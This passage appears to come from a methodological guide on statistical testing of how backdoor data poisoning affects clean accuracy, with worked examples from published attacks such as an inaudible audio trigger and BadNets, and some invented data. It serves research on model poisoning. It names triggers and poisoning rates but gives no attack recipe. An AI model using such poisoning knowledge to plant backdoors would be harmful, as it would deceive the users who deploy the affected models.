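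Extra clean runs don't help rank the attacks, because subtracting one attack's change in accuracy from another's cancels out the baseline. A researcher who only wants the ranking should use the training runs on poisoned models.

### When to stop

A researcher with five runs per arm and a result just short of significance may want to add a few more runs and test again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that repeated testing until the desired result appears inflates false positives, and discusses this risk in automated research systems that decide after each experiment whether to continue. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

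Repeating a significance test as runs are added raises the chance of a false positive. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the probability of at least one false positive in k independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^k, where α is the significance level. For five tests at the 5% level, that is 23%. Tests on a growing set of runs share data, so the rate rises less. With σ known and equally spaced tests, it is about 14% for five tests and 19% for ten. A researcher who could keep adding runs and retesting without limit would eventually get a significant result even if poisoning had no effect.

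The simplest way to avoid inflating the false-positive rate is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. If the researcher wants to look at the results five times, dividing the significance level by five keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%. This is stricter than necessary, since a level of about 1.6% at each look is enough if the looks are equally spaced. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) describes methods that, unlike an ordinary t-test, remain valid whenever the researcher chooses to stop. These include e-values, which measure the evidence against "no change" and can be checked continuously.

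Adding runs because σ turned out larger than expected does much less harm than adding them because the difference was not significant. If scores follow a bell curve, the spread of the runs carries no information about the difference between the means. Even so, the simplest design Knopov and Shvai describe uses the pilot runs only for planning and leaves them out of the final test.

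## Deciding whether one measured difference is real

Suppose a researcher has five clean runs that scored 94.2, 94.3, 94.4, 94.5 and 94.6%, and five poisoned runs that scored 93.9, 94.1, 94.2, 94.3 and 94.5%. The poisoned mean is 0.2 points lower. The researcher should first plot all ten runs and calculate an interval for the difference. They can then test whether the difference could be zero, and whether it is small enough to ignore.

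The plot needs only two rows of dots. A run far from the rest, two separate clusters, or a much wider spread in one arm can make the mean misleading. Among the 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that Knopov and Shvai analysed, the worst tenth scored at least 2 points below the median and the worst network scored 8 points below, a tail that a mean and standard deviation would not show. In the example, the two arms overlap and no run stands out.

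### Welch's t-test and the permutation test

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both arms have the same spread. If v_c and v_p are the variances of the clean and poisoned runs, and each arm has n runs, the standard error of the difference is √((v_c + v_p)/n). In the example the variances are 0.025 and 0.05, so the standard error is 0.12 points and the difference lies 1.63 standard errors below zero. The researcher looks this value up in Student's t distribution with

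(n − 1)(v_c + v_p)² / (v_c² + v_p²)

degrees of freedom. That is 7.2 here, compared with 8 if the variances were equal. The p-value is about 0.15, meaning that if poison had no effect, about 15% of such experiments would show a difference at least this large in one direction or the other. The 95% interval is −0.49 to +0.09 points.

The correction matters more when the spreads differ greatly. *EURO-5K* (2026), which tests language models on EU legal texts, uses Welch's test because the standard deviation over five seeds was 4.3 points for one model and 1.2 for another. Those values reduce the degrees of freedom from 8 to 4.6 and widen the interval by about 14%. A backdoor that makes training less stable would have the same effect.

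Each run counts as one observation. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) applies Welch's test this way to two sets of ten trained networks.

A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. If poisoning has no effect, the labels "clean" and "poisoned" are arbitrary, and every split of the ten scores into two groups of five was equally likely. The means differ by at least 0.2 points in 48 of the 252 possible splits, so p = 48/252 = 0.19.

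With three runs per arm, there are only 20 ways to split the six runs into two arms, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. The test needs at least four runs per arm to reach 5% significance. For runs that share a seed, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, uses a version of the test that flips the signs of the within-pair differences. This version needs at least six pairs to reach 5% significance, because five pairs have only 32 sign patterns and a minimum p-value of 0.06.

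Permutation tests also require the runs to be interchangeable when there is no effect. Equal means don't guarantee this, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes for its paired version of the test. If poisoning widens the spread without changing the mean, a permutation test can have the wrong false-positive rate, and Welch's test is safer.

Some researchers instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs with replacement and recalculates the difference. It is unreliable with very few runs. Knopov and Shvai show that with two runs per arm and noise that comes mostly from differences between seeds, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains a true difference of zero only two-thirds of the time.

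### McNemar's test compares two finished models

Welch's test can't be applied to one clean and one poisoned model, because a single run has no measurable spread. McNemar's test can still give a p-value, because it uses the models' answers to individual test images. Take the earlier pair of models, where 200 images were right only for the clean model and 180 only for the poisoned one. The test ignores the images that both models classify correctly and those that both get wrong. Its statistic is

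(|200 − 180| − 1)² / (200 + 180) = 0.95.

If the two models were equally accurate on the whole population of images, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A difference of 20 images gives a value below 3.84, so it is not significant. With the same 380 images that only one model classified correctly, the net difference would have to be at least 40 to be significant.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separates questions about classifiers from questions about learning algorithms. A company that builds one classifier into an instrument for sorting blood cells wants the best classifier, while a company whose email program learns to filter each user's junk mail wants the best algorithm, because the program will train again for every user. "This attack lowers clean accuracy" is a claim about a training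 procedure, so it raises a question about learning algorithms.

McNemar's test doesn't measure how the result would change with a different training set or different initial weights. Dietterich therefore recommends it for comparing algorithms only when those sources of variation are probably small. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) used an exact version of the test in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* and state the same reservation about their own comparisons. The bootstrap over test examples that *EURO-5K* uses for models with a single seed has the same limitation.

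How misleading McNemar's test is depends on whether identical runs differ in true quality. In Jordan's coin-flip model, the variance of the difference between two identical runs equals the expected number of images that exactly one of them gets right, which is the quantity the test uses. For the 64-epoch networks, about 6% of pairs of identical runs would therefore test as significantly different, close to the intended 5%. After only 4 epochs, when the networks still differed in true quality, about 44% of identical pairs would do so, even without any poison.

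Even for the well-trained networks, if poisoning truly lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, McNemar's test would detect the loss in only about one pair in six.

Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that can run only once. For those that can run ten times, he recommends a test that splits the data in half five times and trains on each half. In a backdoor study, this test would measure the accuracy change for models trained on half the data. Five clean and five poisoned runs on the full training set take the same compute as ten pairs of half-size runs, and they measure the change for models trained on all the data.

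### Fifteen repetitions with spoken commands

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) backdoored classifiers that recognise short spoken words, using a tone too high for people to hear as the trigger. They trained two convolutional networks (CNNs), one small and one large, and an LSTM, which processes a recording step by step, on sets of 10 and 30 words. They ran each experiment 15 times.

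The paper reports clean accuracy as a mean with a "±" value but never defines that value. If it is a standard deviation, the small CNN's clean score of 90.13% (± 0.533) on ten words has a standard error of 0.533/√15, or 0.14 points. With 20 poisoned recordings the mean rose to 90.22%, a gain of 0.09 points, which is smaller than the standard error of the baseline alone.

The table below gives this change and three larger ones. The intervals include only the error in the clean mean, because each poisoned mean combines many more runs.

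| Network and number of words | Clean accuracy | Poisoned recordings | Poisoned accuracy | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, 10 | 90.13 ± 0.533 | 20 | 90.22 | +0.09 | −0.21 to +0.39 |
| Large CNN, 10 | 95.71 ± 0.424 | 80 | 95.85 | +0.14 | −0.09 to +0.37 |
| LSTM, 10 | 91.27 ± 1.217 | 160 | 90.72 | −0.55 | −1.22 to +0.12 |
| LSTM, 30 | 91.45 ± 0.748 | 160 | 91.77 | +0.32 | −0.09 to +0.73 |

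All four intervals include zero. If the ± were already a standard error, they would be almost four times wider.

Koffas and colleagues suggest that the poison may act as a regulariser (see "Why poisoning might lower or raise clean accuracy, and by how much"), since both CNNs scored slightly higher with it on ten words. They add that the differences are small and need further investigation. Their caution is justified. Both CNNs beat their baseline at all four poison levels, but each network's four comparisons share the same 15 clean runs, so they are not independent evidence of a gain. The small CNN's gain also shrank from 0.09 points with 20 poisoned recordings to 0.01 with 80.

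The LSTM lost accuracy on the ten-word task and gained accuracy on the 30-word task. The proposed explanation is that it used its capacity differently in the two tasks, but neither change is distinguishable from zero, so both may be due to chance.

### What the ± refers to

For the small CNN on ten words, the clean column has ± 0.533 and the poisoned columns have values near 0.1. The two kinds of column average different things, so this difference doesn't show that poison makes training five times steadier.

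Koffas and colleagues tried triggers of eight lengths, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the recording or scattered through it in five pieces, for up to 32 triggers in all. Each poisoned column is an average over the triggers, and each trigger's score is probably a mean of 15 runs. If so, the ± in those columns is the spread of 15-run means, which should be √15 (about 3.9) times smaller than the spread of single runs.

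| Network and number of words | ± for clean runs | The same divided by √15 | ± in the poisoned columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, 10 | 0.533 | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Small CNN, 30 | 0.446 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Large CNN, 10 | 0.424 | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| LSTM, 10 | 1.217 | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| LSTM, 30 | 0.748 | 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Large CNN, 30 | 0.539 | 0.14 | 1.53 to 3.62 |

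The prediction fits every row except the last, so the clean ± is very likely a standard deviation over runs and the poisoned ± a standard deviation over triggers. Treating them as the same quantity in Welch's formula would give the wrong standard error.

With 32 triggers, each poisoned mean would be an average over 480 runs, compared with 15 for the clean mean. The square-root rule for a shared baseline gives about 85 clean runs, which would reduce the small CNN's baseline error from 0.14 to 0.06 points.

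Comparing the poisoned columns with each other avoids the noisy baseline. On ten words, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 91.09% with 40 poisoned recordings to 90.72% with 160. If there were 32 triggers, the standard error of that 0.37-point fall is about 0.09, which makes it much better evidence of a loss than the comparison with the clean model. However, Koffas and colleagues always poisoned the first recordings in the dataset, so the loss might be specific to those recordings. On 30 words, the LSTM's accuracy was nearly the same at both levels.

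### When a few runs fail

The large CNN on 30 words scored 95.14% without poison. With 20, 40, 60 and 80 poisoned recordings, it scored 94.82, 94.61, 94.24 and 93.52%. The loss at 80 recordings is 1.62 points, with a ± of 3.62, about 26 times what ordinary run-to-run noise would give. Most runs may have trained normally while a few failed.

If a failed run scores about 3%, the level of guessing among 30 words, it would lower the mean of its trigger's 15 runs by about 6 points and the mean of all 480 runs by about 0.2. Two failed runs at the lowest poison level would lower the mean by 0.38 points and produce a spread of 1.5 between triggers, compared with the reported 0.32 and 1.53. Five failed runs at 60 recordings would give 0.96 and 2.3, compared with the reported 0.90 and 2.29.

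The losses at 40 and 80 recordings correspond to about three and nine failures, respectively. The reported spreads are somewhat wider than that many isolated failures would cause, so some triggers would have to have failed more than once. The totals fit this explanation well, but a few triggers that damage every run could also produce a large spread. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the individual scores.

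A researcher with those scores can check for failed runs in a few minutes by plotting all the runs and looking at the training loss of the lowest-scoring ones. A failed run usually has a high training loss as well as poor test accuracy. Koffas and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for 20 epochs, so a run that was slow to start might have stopped before it learned anything. Repeating the low-scoring seeds with a longer wait before stopping would test this.

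The paper should then report three things for each arm:

- the number of failed runs out of the total
- the mean over all runs, which estimates Δ as defined earlier
- the mean over the runs that trained properly

The last figure is often more useful in practice, because anyone who got a classifier with 3% accuracy would train it again. The rule for what counts as a failure, such as a validation accuracy below 50%, has to be the same in both arms, and the researcher should set it before looking at the test scores. Otherwise, the researcher could use the rule to discard inconvenient runs.

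The absence of failures in the baseline is weak evidence that the poison causes them. If nine runs in 480 failed at the highest level, the failure rate was 1.9%, and at that rate 15 clean runs would contain no failures about 75% of the time. Knopov and Shvai warn that rare failures also undermine equivalence tests, because five runs per arm often include none, which makes the two procedures look more alike than they are.

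### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The LSTM's 0.55-point drop in accuracy on ten words has a p-value of about 0.10, but the 95% interval extends to a drop of 1.22 points, which would mean 14% more errors. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) notes that researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for proof of no effect, and recommends testing directly whether an effect is too small to matter.

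The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The researcher chooses a margin m before the experiment, then tests the claim that the true change is −m or lower and the claim that it is +m or higher. If the researcher can reject both claims at the 5% level, they conclude that the true change lies within the margin. Both claims can be rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

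For the small CNN on ten words, the poisoned mean is precise enough to treat as exact. The 90% interval around the gain of 0.09 is then 0.09 ± 1.76 × 0.14, or about −0.15 to +0.33.

With a margin of 0.5 points, the p-values for the two tests are below 0.001 and about 0.005, so the experiment shows equivalence. With a margin of 0.25, the lower test still succeeds (p = 0.01), but the upper one fails (p = 0.13). The data can't rule out that the poison raises accuracy by 0.3 points.

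An attacker may not mind a gain in accuracy, in which case the researcher can use only the lower test, known as a non-inferiority test. The small CNN passes this test even with the margin of 0.25. The researcher also has to choose between one test and two before seeing the results.

A significance test and an equivalence test answer different questions, so all four combinations of results are possible.

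| Different from zero? | Within the margin? | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Any change is too small to matter | Small CNN of Koffas and colleagues, margin 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | A real change, but too small to matter | Two fine-tuning step sizes in Knopov and Shvai, margin 2 |
| Yes | No | A real change that may matter | BadNets at 10% poisoning in Xu and colleagues, margin 0.5 |
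| No | No | Undecided | Small CNN of Koffas and colleagues, margin 0.25 |

The second row covers BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, 25 for each step size. The difference was 0.84 points, with a 90% interval of 0.67 to 1.01. With a margin of 1 point, this result would not establish equivalence, because the upper end of the interval exceeds the margin by 0.01 points.

For the ten runs at the start of this section, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy is −0.43 to +0.03 points. The poisoned models therefore count as equivalent to the clean ones within 0.5 points but not within 0.25, even though the difference was not significant.

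### Choosing the margin

Few backdoor papers state how large a drop in clean accuracy would be acceptable to a user. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) do so in *Pick your Poison*. They tested methods for removing backdoors and stopped each method once it had lowered the model's accuracy by more than 2 points, for example from 95% to below 93%. They knew of no other paper on backdoor defences that specified such a limit.

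Their 2-point limit applies to defences and would be too loose for measuring an attack. In their CIFAR-10 results, the model without a backdoor scored 95.3% and the models with six different backdoors scored 94.7 to 95.4%. On ImageNet, the changes ranged from −0.8 to +0.3 points. All these changes are well within 2 points, so a margin that wide would not distinguish between the attacks. Losing 2 points may also matter a lot to a user, because at 95% accuracy it means 40% more errors.

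A defender might accept that loss to remove a known backdoor. Someone testing whether poisoning detectably changes clean accuracy needs a much smaller margin, perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 points.

Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In one case study, the decision was whether to adopt a more complicated training method, and they judged that a gain below 0.01 on a quality score from 0 to 1 would not justify the added complexity. For a buyer with an accuracy target, the margin could be the gap between the expected accuracy and the target.

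A margin can also come from measurements. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two ways of reading information from a language model's internal activations, sets its margin at twice a tolerance measured in its own experiments. A backdoor study could similarly base its margin on training settings. If users regard two step sizes as interchangeable, and the resulting models differ by 0.3 points in clean accuracy, then a 0.3-point change from poisoning is no larger than one users already accept.

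The run-to-run standard deviation is a poor basis for the margin of acceptable accuracy loss, because the least stable training procedure would get the widest margin. If a model's accuracy varied widely between runs, an attack could lower it by several percentage points and still fall within the margin.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes the test meaningless, since any experiment passes with a wide enough margin. The small CNN would pass with a margin of 0.34. When the right value is debatable, the researcher can name one main margin in advance and report others beside it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does this with a main margin of 5 points and alternatives of 3 and 7. Publishing the 90% interval lets readers apply their own margin.

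## Combining results across datasets, architectures and poisoning rates

Backdoor researchers often test an attack in many settings. Suppose a researcher tests one attack on four datasets with four architectures. Each of the 16 combinations has its own clean and poisoned runs and its own p-value. If poisoning has no effect anywhere and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. A paper could report a combination with a false positive as one where poisoning improves clean accuracy.

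Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, criticise counting the datasets with p-values below 0.05. They simulated 100 tests, some of them correlated, with no real difference in any, and repeated this 1,000 times. Counting produced at least one false claim in 94% of the repetitions.

### Correcting for many tests

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive in the grid at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the N p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts the cells before it as significant.

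The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/N, then counts that cell and every cell with a smaller p-value as significant.

Here are five invented p-values from a grid of 16 cells, where the other eleven are above 0.05.

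| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| 2 | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0036 | 0.0094 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0038 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0042 | 0.0156 |

Holm's procedure accepts two cells and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four.

Holm's procedure suits a claim about a particular cell, where a single false positive would make the conclusion wrong. It works however the tests depend on each other, whereas the usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a search for cells worth rerunning with more seeds, where a few false leads do little harm. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, make a similar distinction between trials that look for one best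 treatment and early trials that select several for further testing.

Testing many cells requires some correction for multiple comparisons. If poisoning changes accuracy in 5 of 105 cells, uncorrected tests at the 5% level with 80% power would detect about four of the real changes and produce about five false positives, so more than half of the significant results would be false.

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) considers the false discovery rate less suitable for machine learning because the researcher has to choose an acceptable rate. That objection seems weak, since the 5% in Holm's procedure is also a choice.

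Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real changes harder to detect. In a grid of 16 comparisons, a difference has to be 2.96 standard errors from zero to pass Holm's first threshold, instead of 1.96 without correction. Detecting a change of 0.2 points when the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.15 points then takes 17 runs per arm instead of 9. A researcher who names one main comparison in advance, such as the average change over the grid, can test it at the full 5% level.

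Sometimes the question is how many cells have an effect, rather than which ones. To claim an effect in at least u cells, one can set aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and test whether the rest could all come from cells with no effect. Dror and colleagues used this approach to compare two parsers, programs that analyse sentence structure, on seven kinds of English text. One parser scored higher on all seven, with p-values from 0.005 to 0.17. Only one of these differences is significant under Holm's procedure, but Fisher's method, which combines p-values by multiplying them, supports a claim of at least five. Fisher's method requires independent tests, however, and in the simulation with correlated tests it led to false claims 23% of the time.

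### One clean baseline for several attacks

Tests become dependent when several attacks share the same clean runs, since an unlucky baseline makes them all look better than they are. With n runs per attack and n₀ clean runs, two estimated changes have a correlation of

n / (n + n₀).

The correlation is 0.5 when the baseline and every attack have the same number of runs, and 0.2 when the baseline has four times as many runs as each attack. *dunnettTest function*, an R documentation page, gives the general formula for attacks with unequal numbers of runs. The correlation is lower if the attacks share only some of their clean runs, a case that *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* covers. If two attacks each have ten poisoned runs and ten clean runs, and share five of the clean runs, the correlation is 0.25.

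When all attacks are compared with the same clean runs, counting how many raise or lower clean accuracy gives almost no evidence of an effect. Suppose 16 attacks have no effect on clean accuracy, and each has as many runs as the baseline. The 17 mean accuracies are equally likely to fall in any order, so the number of attacks that beat the baseline is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16. The chance that at least 12 of the 16 changes have the same sign is therefore 10 in 17, or 59%. With separate clean runs for each attack, it would be only 8%.

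Clinical researchers disagree about whether a shared control group calls for a correction. *The use of complex clinical trials* explains that, compared with separate controls, a shared control makes at least one false positive less likely, makes two or more false positives more likely, and leaves the expected number unchanged. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that trials of distinct treatments should not have to adjust for multiplicity. Their argument could apply to a paper that reports nine unrelated attacks separately, but it doesn't help a reader who sees eight of the nine beat the baseline and concludes that poisoning generally improves accuracy.

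Dunnett's test sets its threshold to account for the correlation between comparisons that share a clean baseline. For nine attacks and many runs, a difference has to reach about 2.69 standard errors to count as significant, compared with 2.77 if the researcher divides the 5% significance level by nine.

### Signs and ranks across independent cells

In the original grid, each cell has its own clean runs, so counting the cells where accuracy rose or fell is more informative. Suppose accuracy rose in 12 of the 16 cells. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of 12 or more rises would be 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling this to allow for either direction gives p ≈ 0.08. Demšar's table of critical values for this sign test lists 12 out of 16 as significant at 5%, which matches a bell-curve approximation. The exact calculation requires 13.

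The sign test can work with very few runs per cell. In the earlier example of a true 0.2-point loss, a single pair of runs shows the wrong sign about one time in six. With one pair in each of the 16 cells, at least 13 cells would show a loss in about 70% of experiments.

Some researchers count only the significant wins and losses. Demšar objects that this makes the comparison less reliable. If one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 datasets, chance could not explain the overall result, even if no single win were significant.

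The sign test ignores the size of each change. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the rises and the falls separately. If there is no effect, the two sums should be similar. For 12 rises and 4 falls, the result depends on where the falls rank:

- If the falls are the four smallest changes, their ranks add up to 10 and p ≈ 0.001.
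- If they are the four largest, their ranks add up to 58 and p ≈ 0.6.

The Wilcoxon test is less sensitive to outliers than a t-test and doesn't need normally distributed data, but it assumes the changes are spread symmetrically around their centre. Rounding weakens the test by producing ties, so it would be a poor fit for whole-percentage scores like those of Yu and colleagues.

Neither test accounts for how precisely the researcher measured each cell. A change of 0.3 points has the same rank whether it comes from two runs or two hundred. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, criticise the signed-rank test for treating all measured differences as equally uncertain.

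Both tests also require independent cells, but four architectures tested on one dataset share its test images and perhaps its peculiarities. Demšar uses the number of datasets as the sample size. A cautious researcher could average the results of the four architectures within each dataset, but with only four datasets, neither test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.125. At least six datasets are needed to reach 0.05.

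To rank several attacks, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks them within each dataset and then averages each attack's ranks across datasets. The shared baseline doesn't affect the ranks, but four datasets are too few for this test as well. With nine attacks and four datasets, two average ranks have to differ by 6.0 places out of a possible 8 before Demšar's follow-up test counts them as different.

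### Averages and variation in a random-effects model

A random-effects model estimates the average change and how much the true change varies between cells. It weights each cell by its precision. The calculation has five steps.

1. For each cell, subtract the clean mean from the poisoned mean to get the estimated change y.
2. Calculate its standard error s from the spread of the runs, as in Welch's test.
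3. Give the cell the weight w = 1/s² and calculate the weighted average of the changes, m.
4. Calculate Q = Σ w(y − m)². If all k cells had the same true change, Q would average k − 1. Any excess gives an estimate of the variance between cells, τ² = (Q − k + 1) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw), or zero if this is negative.
5. Recalculate the average with the weights 1/(s² + τ²). Its standard error is one divided by the square root of the sum of these weights.

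The four cells below are invented, and so are the two attacks. Changes and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Cell | Standard error | Weight in step 3 | Change, attack A | Change, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, convolutional network | 0.1 | 100 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Dataset 1, transformer | 0.1 | 100 | +0.05 | +0.4 |
| Dataset 2, convolutional network | 0.2 | 25 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
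| Dataset 2, transformer | 0.2 | 25 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

For attack A, the weighted average is zero and Q is 1.0, less than the 3 expected from noise alone, so τ² is zero. The average has a standard error of 0.06. With a t multiplier of 3.18 for four cells, the 95% interval is −0.20 to +0.20.

For attack B, the average in step 3 is −0.02, almost the same as for A, but Q is 49.4. That gives τ² = 46.4/165 = 0.28, so the true change varies between cells with a standard deviation of about 0.53 points. The new average is +0.02 with a standard error of 0.28, and the interval is −0.86 to +0.90.

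The average effect could be reported as zero for both attacks, but A barely changes accuracy in any cell, while B changes it substantially in every cell, with gains and losses that cancel. Stopping at step 3 would also give B's average a standard error of only 0.06, which ignores the variation between cells.

Dror and colleagues compared two programs that label words by part of speech. One scored higher on 13 languages and the other on 10, with an average gap of 0.14 points. Under Holm's procedure, the difference is statistically significant on six languages, and each program scored higher on three of them. Dror and colleagues' estimate that the programs differ on at least 16 languages therefore can't mean that one program is better on all 16.

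Four cells give only a rough estimate of τ. Even if every cell were measured perfectly, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With three runs per arm, the standard errors in step 2 are also unreliable, and a cell whose runs happen to give similar results gets too much weight. Pooling the run-to-run spread across similar cells makes the standard errors more reliable.

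A mixed model combines the results using the individual runs. It treats each run's accuracy as the sum of its cell's clean accuracy, a change if the run is poisoned, and noise. The change is an overall average plus a deviation for each cell, and the researcher can add deviations shared by all the cells of one dataset or architecture. Shared baselines need no special treatment, because each clean run enters the model only once.

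*Time for a change* (2016) notes that no standard significance test combines repeated cross-validation results from several datasets into one overall decision. This is difficult because the repetitions reuse the same training examples. Demšar mentions versions of standard tests that accept repeated results if they are independent. Runs with fresh seeds and newly chosen poisoned images are independent if the rest of the training set is held fixed.

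Corani and colleagues use a Bayesian model similar to the random-effects model. It allows for occasional datasets with extreme results and estimates the probability that the difference on a new dataset will be negative, negligible or positive. By default, they count any difference within 1 point as negligible, which is too wide a range for most changes caused by poisoning.

Corani and colleagues' model also pulls each dataset's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when the estimate is noisy. In the invented example, B's change of +0.5 would shrink to about +0.44, or to about +0.1 if τ were only 0.1. They prove that this shrinkage lowers the average squared error of the estimates.

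### Comparing the effect on two architectures

Attack B seems to raise clean accuracy in transformers and lower it in convolutional networks. To test whether the effect of poisoning depends on the architecture, the researcher subtracts one architecture's change in accuracy from the other's within each dataset. This is called an interaction test. On dataset 1 the difference is 0.9 points, with a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, which is strong evidence that the effect differs between the two architectures on that dataset.

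Testing each architecture separately can't show whether poisoning affects them differently. Suppose poisoning changes clean accuracy by −0.25 points for one network and −0.10 for another, each with a standard error of 0.10. The first change is significant (p = 0.01) and the second isn't (p = 0.32). But the difference between them is 0.15 points with a standard error of 0.14 (p = 0.29), so the data don't show that poisoning affects the two networks differently.

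Two changes can also differ significantly from each other when neither is significant on its own. For the LSTM of Koffas and colleagues, neither the loss on ten words nor the gain on 30 words was significant, yet the two changes differ by 0.87 points with a standard error of about 0.37 (p ≈ 0.03). This p-value overstates the evidence, however, because the pair was picked out for its large difference from results for several networks and poison levels.

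An interaction, the difference between two effects, is estimated from four means instead of two, which doubles the variance of the estimate. At σ = 0.15, detecting an interaction of 0.2 points takes 18 runs in each of four arms, or 72 in total, while detecting a single effect of the same size takes 18 in total.

### Trends over poisoning rates

If poison affects clean accuracy, more poison will usually have a larger effect. If the clean models happen to score unusually high or low, the estimated effect shifts equally at every poisoning rate, so this can't produce a gradual decline among the poisoned models. A steady trend is also unlikely to arise by chance. If poisoning had no effect, mean accuracies at six poisoning rates would consistently rise or consistently fall with the rate in only about one in 360 experiments.

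The simplest analysis fits a straight line, accuracy = a + b × p, where p is the poisoning rate in percent. With equal numbers of runs at each rate, the slope is

b = Σ(p − p̄)(A − Ā) / Σ(p − p̄)²,

where A is the mean accuracy at each rate and the bars mark averages over the rates. Its standard error is σ/√(r Σ(p − p̄)²) for r runs at each rate. Here are invented means of three runs each, with σ = 0.15.

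| Poisoning rate | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clean accuracy | 94.42% | 94.45% | 94.36% | 94.41% | 94.30% | 94.21% |

The slope is −0.021 points per percent of poison (standard error 0.010, p ≈ 0.04), or a loss of 0.21 points at 10% poison, with a standard error of 0.10. Comparing only the 10% models with the clean ones gives the same loss, but the standard error rises to 0.12 and the result is not significant. Leaving out the clean runs barely changes the slope, so clean runs that happened to score high don't explain the decline.

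If the researcher only wanted the loss at 10%, nine clean runs and nine at 10% would measure it more precisely, with a standard error of 0.07. The intermediate rates are useful for checking the shape of the relationship.

In this example, the 10% models account for about two-thirds of Σ(p − p̄)², so they largely determine the slope. The fitted line is weak evidence about rates below 1%. A mild regularising effect might raise accuracy at low rates before false labels reduce it at high ones, and a straight line cannot show both changes. The researcher should plot the means and test whether a curve, or a separate mean for each rate, fits clearly better. Here too, each run needs its own random choice of poisoned images.

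### When a percentage point means different things

With several datasets, a researcher can fit a slope in each cell and combine the slopes in a random-effects model, but must first decide whether changes in accuracy on different datasets are comparable. Demšar quotes an earlier doubt about whether averaging error rates across unrelated problems is meaningful. This matters especially in backdoor benchmarks such as that of Wu and colleagues, where the clean accuracy of one network ranges from 58% to 98% across datasets.

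A half-point loss of accuracy means 25% more errors on a dataset where accuracy is 98%, but about 1% more where it is 58%. If poisoning always raised the number of errors by 5%, accuracy would fall by 0.1 points on the first dataset and 2.1 on the second. The effect would then vary widely between cells when measured in points, but not when measured as a ratio of errors.

The likely cause of the accuracy change can guide the choice between ratios and percentage points. Ratios suit a loss of training data, which multiplies the error rate by roughly the same factor on datasets with similar learning curves. If the errors come from clean images that happen to resemble triggered ones, percentage points are more suitable because such images add a fixed share of errors. To combine ratios, the researcher uses the logarithm of the ratio of the poisoned error rate to the clean one. Dividing the standard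 error of the accuracy change by the error rate gives the approximate standard error of this logarithm.

The scale also affects the weights. Suppose run-to-run noise follows √(error/(2n)), where n is now the number of test images. In step 3, the 98% dataset then gets about 28 times the weight of the 58% one if the researcher works in points, but the 58% dataset gets about 18 times the weight of the other with log ratios. A large τ² evens out the weights. When τ² is small, the average effect comes mostly from one dataset, and the scale determines which. The researcher should therefore fix the scale before seeing the results and publish the clean and poisoned accuracies for every cell, so readers can repeat the analysis on the other scale.

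## Changes reported for image and graph models

Most published clean-accuracy changes for image classifiers come from comparing one poisoned run with one clean run. The table below assumes one run of each when a paper mentions no repeats. Negative changes are drops in clean accuracy.

| Study and task | Runs per arm | Test examples | Clean accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits, 90 single-target attacks | 1 | 10,000 | 99.5% | −0.17 to +0.05 |
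| Gu and colleagues, digits, all-to-all attack | 1 | 10,000 | 99.5% | +0.03 |
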